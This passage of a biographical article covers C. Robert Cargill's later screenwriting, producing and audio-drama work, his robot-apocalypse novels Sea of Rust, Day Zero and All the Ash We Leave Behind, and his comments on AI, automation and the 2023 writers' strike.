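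### Ted Bundy and other scripts

Cargill wrote *No Man of God* (2021) without Derrickson, under the pseudonym Kit Lesser. It is about Bill Hagmaier (Elijah Wood), an FBI agent who got to know the serial killer Ted Bundy. It bothered Cargill that so many films and shows had sold the myth of Bundy and, in a way, glorified him. The more he read about the case, the less mysterious or amazing he found Bundy, and he wanted a film that made this clear.

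He returned to the world of *The Black Phone* with "Dreamkill", a segment Derrickson directed for the found-footage anthology *V/H/S/85* (2023). He also wrote two short films, *As They Continue to Fall* (2016) and *Shadowprowler* (2021).

### Crooked Highway

Cargill now also produces films that other people write or direct. He and Derrickson do most of this through their company, Crooked Highway, which also made the *Black Phone* films with Blumhouse. In December 2020 they signed a first-look deal with Blumhouse's television division, which gives it the first chance to take on their projects. They later signed a first-look deal for feature films with Sony's Screen Gems label. They said they liked Screen Gems' commitment to putting "thoughtful, intense, genre films" in theaters, according to Bloody Disgusting's *Scott Derrickson & C. Robert Cargill Sign First Look Deal*.

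*The Gorge* (2025), a monster movie with Anya Taylor-Joy and Miles Teller, is the only finished feature Cargill has produced but not written. Derrickson directed it. Apple TV+ released it, so it has no box-office figure to compare with the others.

Three more films are in development, and none had come out by early December 2026:

- *Road of Bones* is the only one that Cargill is writing. It comes from a 2022 novel by Christopher Golden about an American documentary maker on the Kolyma Highway in Siberia, which gulag prisoners built and where, according to legend, hundreds of thousands of them lie under the road. Derrickson is to direct and co-write. There was no cast or release date in 2025, when the news appeared in Fangoria's *Scott Derrickson Is Adapting Horror Novel ROAD OF BONES*.
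- *Ghost Eaters*, at Screen Gems, comes from a 2022 novel by Clay McLeod Chapman about a drug that lets people see and talk to the dead. Maggie Levin, a filmmaker who is married to Derrickson, will write and direct, according to 1428 Elm's *Movie adaptation of Clay McLeod Chapman's "Ghost Eaters" under development*. This also dates from 2025.
- *Mouthwashing* is the newest. Sony bought the rights to the 2024 video game, in which the crew of a spaceship is stranded after a crash that their mutilated captain may have caused. Karyn Kusama will direct from a script by Phil Hay and Matt Manfredi, who wrote her film *The Invitation*, as reported on October 29 by Amber T (2026), in *MOUTHWASHING Film Adaptation Officially In The Works From Two Big Horror Hitters*.

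An announcement doesn't guarantee a film, as *Deus Ex* and *The Outer Limits* showed. *Mouthwashing* at least has a director, writers and a studio.

### Midnight Radio

Cargill's latest finished work is *Midnight Radio*, a nine-part audio drama that he and Derrickson created and co-wrote. Hawke plays the host of a late-night AM radio show about conspiracies. One night a man calls and claims to have been part of a secret American space mission, and the story unfolds in real time from there. The cast also includes Vincent D'Onofrio, Willa Fitzgerald and Noah Centineo.

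Hawke, Derrickson and Cargill made the series without financial backing, and iHeart, the radio and podcast company, joined as distributor. Derrickson said they wanted "zero creative restrictions" (Amber T, 2026, *Ethan Hawke Is Your MIDNIGHT RADIO Host In New Horror Podcast*). None of them had made an audio drama before. Audio is a sensible choice for people funding their own work, because a story about a lost space mission costs very little to produce when the audience only hears about it over the phone.

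The first episode came out on October 22, 2026. New ones are due every Thursday until the last on December 17, so it is too early to judge the whole story.

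## What are his novels about, and where does AI come in?

Cargill has published four novels, a novella and a collection of stories. He started with fantasy, but half of his books are about robots that wipe out humanity.

*Dreams and Shadows* (2013), his first published novel, and its sequel, *Queen of the Dark Things* (2014), are urban fantasies, meaning that the magic goes on in a modern city. The city is Austin, and the hero is a mage named Colby Stevens. The main characters have lost their memories, which cuts them off from the magical realm of their past, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cargill, C Robert*. (The same entry dates the sequel to 2015.)

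Cargill drew on folklore for both books and wanted to explain its history without forcing it into the plot, so he put extra chapters between the main ones and wrote them like entries in a guidebook. He said in Paste's *C. Robert Cargill Talks a Post-Human World Run by Robots* that a film could never stop for that, and that this was one reason he kept writing novels. He had meant *Dreams and Shadows* to stand alone until his publisher asked for a second book. He also told Paste that he would write a third and final one later that year, but the encyclopedia's list, updated in September 2025, still has only two. *No Thinking Thing* (2017), a Tor.com review of his next novel, called the pair "darkly delightful" in passing.

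Cargill's story collection, *We Are Where the Nightmares Go and Other Stories*, is horror, with zombie dinosaurs and several small-town apocalypses. The Austin Chronicle reported in June 2018 that it had come out that week, though some lists date it to 2019. Cargill writes stories whenever he is between jobs or waiting for an editor, because he hates not working. When his publisher, Harper Voyager, asked what he wanted to do next, he said he had half a book and could write the rest. He also has stories in two anthologies, *Midian Unmade* (2015) and *Resist* (2018).

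### Sea of Rust

On the Wichita Public Library podcast *I Want to Be Where the Humans Aren't* (2023), Cargill said he had noticed that people always win in stories about robot uprisings. He wanted to see what would happen if they lost, and decided he had to write that book because he thought nobody had. *Paul Di Filippo reviews C. Robert Cargill* (2017), a review in the magazine *Locus*, lists several earlier stories like it, including Ariel Winter's *Barren Cove*, in which only robots are left.

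*Sea of Rust* (2017) is set 30 years after robots rose up and 15 years after they murdered the last human, according to HarperCollins' page for the novel. No hidden group of human survivors appears. Cargill thought a film studio would have insisted on one, and many readers keep expecting it until they are too far into the book to stop reading.

The Sea of Rust is a stretch of the old Midwestern Rust Belt that has become a robot graveyard. Robots can live indefinitely if they can replace whatever breaks, but parts are running out. Brittle, the narrator, is a Caregiver, a model people built to look after them. She now searches the desert for robots that are breaking down, takes their parts, and trades those parts for the ones she needs. In the first chapter she follows a failing robot and gently promises him that he will be okay. After he shuts down, she strips him for parts, telling herself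 that this is a better death than going mad alone.

Mercer, another Caregiver, is dying and ambushes Brittle for her parts. She gets away, but soon learns that she is dying too and that Mercer has the parts that could save her. Before they can fight, something called CISSUS attacks the town where she has taken shelter.

CISSUS is a One World Intelligence (OWI), an enormous AI that runs on mainframe computers. An OWI captures free robots, uploads their minds into its own, and uses their bodies as "facets", or remote limbs. The OWIs have fought one another, and only CISSUS and VIRGIL remain. Brittle escapes and ends up guiding a small party across the desert. The party includes Mercer and possibly a traitor. One member, Rebekah, is on a mission that could decide the future of all robots.

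Cargill calls the novel a robot western. He borrowed most from the Italian westerns of the 1960s, in which heroes could lose and villains could go unpunished, but he also refers to American ones. Seven robots cross the desert, presumably a reference to *The Magnificent Seven*, and he says the ending is very much *The Wild Bunch*.

Cargill spent months working out how to write as a robot. Brittle, his robot narrator, can't smell, taste or feel the heat, so Cargill couldn't use three of the senses that writers most rely on to describe a place. Robots don't eat or sleep either, which ruled out the campfire scene where characters in an adventure story usually stop and talk. Instead, he trapped the party underground during a bombardment.

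Memory was harder. People's memories change a little each time they recall them, and Cargill thinks this is how they get over terrible events. His robots remember everything perfectly. They could delete a bad memory, but they would lose part of who they are. When a robot starts to fail, its overheated drives mix up the files and it relives its past as hallucinations. This let Cargill write about dying and bring back what Brittle did in the war.

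Cargill held back Brittle's gender for the first few chapters so that readers who had assumed she was male would have to reconsider. When a 70-year-old man at a signing asked him to explain this, since robots have no genitals, Cargill told him he had almost understood the point.

Brittle does not want to be human. Cargill dislikes fictional robots who do, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and he thought Data's brother Lore had a good point when he asked why anyone would want that. But Cargill's robots spent their early years among people and picked up their habits, as children do from their parents, and Brittle is annoyed to find that she is very much like the humans she rejects.

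Cargill says *Sea of Rust* is "a very political book", though he tried hard to keep it from looking like one. He thought of the free robots as extreme libertarians and the OWIs as extreme collectivists. The OWIs offer a peaceful, not unpleasant existence, but nobody who joins them can ever make a choice again. One free robot, Murka, has the US Constitution scrawled on his chest, and Cargill compared him to a fringe uncle who makes sense for the first five minutes.

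In the book's history, humans fall partly because robots take their jobs. People without jobs can't buy anything, and the rich hold on to what they have. One of the great AIs says humanity is heading for destruction because it can't choose between pure capitalism and pure socialism. When Paste asked Cargill if he agreed, he said he partly did. He explained that the AI is trying to start a fight, because it knows people can't resist that argument. But he thinks automation will force something like that choice, and that "all roads lead to socialism".

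Di Filippo found the plot gripping and the robots strange enough to be interesting, though he thought it odd that robots from a future in which people lived to 150 still used USB sticks and hard drives. Cargill has said he did this on purpose, because invented technology looks silly as a book ages, while anyone who knows computers can understand a robot running out of RAM. His reasoning is more convincing for RAM than for USB sticks. Publishers Weekly called *Sea of Rust* "effective", and Tor.com's reviewer thought it "stunningly accomplished". It was nominated for the 2018 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British science fiction prize, according to Fantastic Fiction's *C Robert Cargill*.

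### Day Zero

Brittle often says that intelligence is the ability to defy your own programming. Cargill thinks people do this constantly, for instance when they are hungry but skip the burger, or when somebody annoys them but they keep quiet. A robot would be doing it if it refused to lift a girder because it would rather read a book. Cargill said the trouble is that people would want a machine that could think like this but would also want to control it.

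*Day Zero* (2021), a prequel, is about Pounce, a robot who breaks free of human control. He is a nanny in the shape of a furry, upright tiger, and he looks after eight-year-old Ezra in a future city called Austintonio. A movement to free at least some robots is under way, led by a free robot named Isaac, after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Then an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics, kills Isaac and all his followers, and war breaks out. Reading Reality's *A- #BookReview* (2025), a blog review of the next book, explains that humans were planning to kill all the robots, and that the robots struck first with the help of some rogue programming.

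In Cargill's own pitch for the book, Pounce must decide whether to fight for his freedom or protect the boy his makers programmed him to love. When people ask Cargill if it is *Calvin and Hobbes* (the comic strip about a boy and his tiger) at the end of the world, he says it absolutely is.

Pounce picks Ezra. They spend the next few days trying to reach a possible refuge outside the city while other robots hunt them, and Pounce turns out to be very good at fighting. (Cargill also let him smell, because a nanny has to notice diapers.)

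This choice is awkward for Brittle's definition of intelligence. Pounce ends up doing what he was made for, so it is hard to tell whether he is choosing or obeying. Di Filippo (2021), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Day Zero by C. Robert Cargill*, described Pounce's devotion as partly programming and partly free will. The uprising makes the free will more convincing, because Pounce could now leave, and robots all around him are killing people. He might still love Ezra only because somebody designed him to. But Cargill thinks people have programming too, and one could say much the same about parents' love for their children.

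Di Filippo enjoyed *Day Zero* as much as *Sea of Rust*, even though readers of the earlier book know that humanity is doomed. His one complaint was that the robots' dialogue in the later fights sounds like Bruce Willis talking to a sidekick. He also found these robots less alien than Brittle and her companions, probably because they still live among people. That may appeal to other readers. *Booklist*, a review magazine for librarians, praised Pounce as "deeply human" in a review quoted in Subterranean Press' *Announcing ALL THE ASH WE LEAVE BEHIND by C. Robert Cargill* (2025). Cargill says his readers disagree about which novel is better, and he is glad they do.

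### All the Ash We Leave Behind

In March 2023, Cargill was writing a third robot story in the little spare time he had while making *The Gorge* in London. Subterranean Press published it in July 2025 as *All the Ash We Leave Behind*. The novella is about 120 pages long and was released as an ebook and in 1,000 signed hardcovers.

Three years into the war, a nanny robot wanders the wasteland, grieving for a child who died in his care. He calls himself only "Nanny," even in his own thoughts, but readers of *Day Zero* will know who he is, and the robot tiger on the cover is another clue. During a storm he shelters in a ruined house and finds two robots protecting Celeste, a teenage girl. He goes with them to Confederation, a settlement where humans and free robots live together.

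Confederation is a huge shelter that could survive a nuclear bomb and has enough supplies for centuries. It has a human mayor and a robot mayor, but the humans and robots don't trust each other. Celeste is one of very few women and girls there, and Nanny can tell that somebody has abused her. Nanny then has to help solve a murder, according to Publishers Weekly's *All the Ash We Leave Behind* (2025).

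In *Sea of Rust*, the choice is between lonely freedom and joining an OWI. The novella adds a third option, as people and robots in Confederation try to govern themselves together. The attempt goes badly, and it could not have lasted long anyway, because the dates in *Sea of Rust* put the last human's death about 12 years later.

It also takes away the purpose Pounce chose in *Day Zero*. The *Locus* review, excerpted in Subterranean Press' *Locus on ALL THE ASH WE LEAVE BEHIND by C. Robert Cargill* (2025), found that Cargill was now less interested in the line between humans and robots than in the nostalgia and "loss of purpose" they share. In Celeste, Nanny finds somebody to protect again.

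Reviewers disagreed about whether to start with this book. Publishers Weekly said newcomers would have no trouble. Reading Reality called it "an utter heartbreaker", but only for people who have read *Day Zero*, since the ending depends on caring about the boy. Both may be right, because a newcomer could follow the plot without being moved by the ending.

### What he has said about AI

In *IT'S THEIR WORLD NOW*, an essay for his British publisher, Cargill (2017) said he had set out to write a pulpy yarn with "plenty of Robot PEW-PEW" and became interested in the real questions about AI while researching it. The week *Sea of Rust* came out, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Cargill jokingly thanked him on Twitter for plugging the book.

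In the same essay he called the robot war the "fanciful, pulpy conclusion" of his ideas and hoped it would stay fiction. He was much more worried about unemployment. For example, if cars drove themselves and stopped crashing, nobody would need to tow wrecks, repair crash damage or insure against it, and he doubted that new industries would hire the people who had done that work.

He was still saying this on the Wichita podcast in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. He thought people overlooked what he called "non-sentient AI", software that can convince you it has a mind when it doesn't. He thought conscious machines were still a long way off, but that many jobs would soon be lost. He gave an example from work, where many artists were drawing concepts for *The Gorge*. He expected studios to save money by having directors describe their ideas to an AI and pick the picture they liked.

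He was less impressed by ChatGPT itself. A friend had asked it to calculate the compound interest on her mortgage, and every answer was wrong. That example soon became dated, since current models do such sums easily.

Cargill is fairly cheerful about humanity's future, even though he has written about its extinction. He pointed out that science fiction writers were once sure the world would become overpopulated, but had failed to consider what would happen when more women got an education. His editor on *Sea of Rust*, who had also edited Asimov's last books, told him that Asimov was a pessimist selling optimism, while Cargill was "an optimist selling pessimism".

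Six weeks after the podcast came out, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike, mainly over pay and working conditions but also over AI. The Week's *Screenwriters on strike* quotes Cargill's best-known line from the strike, that anyone who thought Hollywood already felt "samey" should wait until it was "just the same 100 people rewriting ChatGPT".

Fortune (2023) reported that under the deal that ended the strike, an AI cannot be a credited writer, and studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Studios also can't force writers to use AI or pay them a lower rewrite fee for working on an AI draft, according to Written By, the guild's magazine. The guild has since met with every major studio about AI, and as of 2025 it had seen no evidence that studios were using AI to generate scripts or giving writers AI drafts to rewrite.
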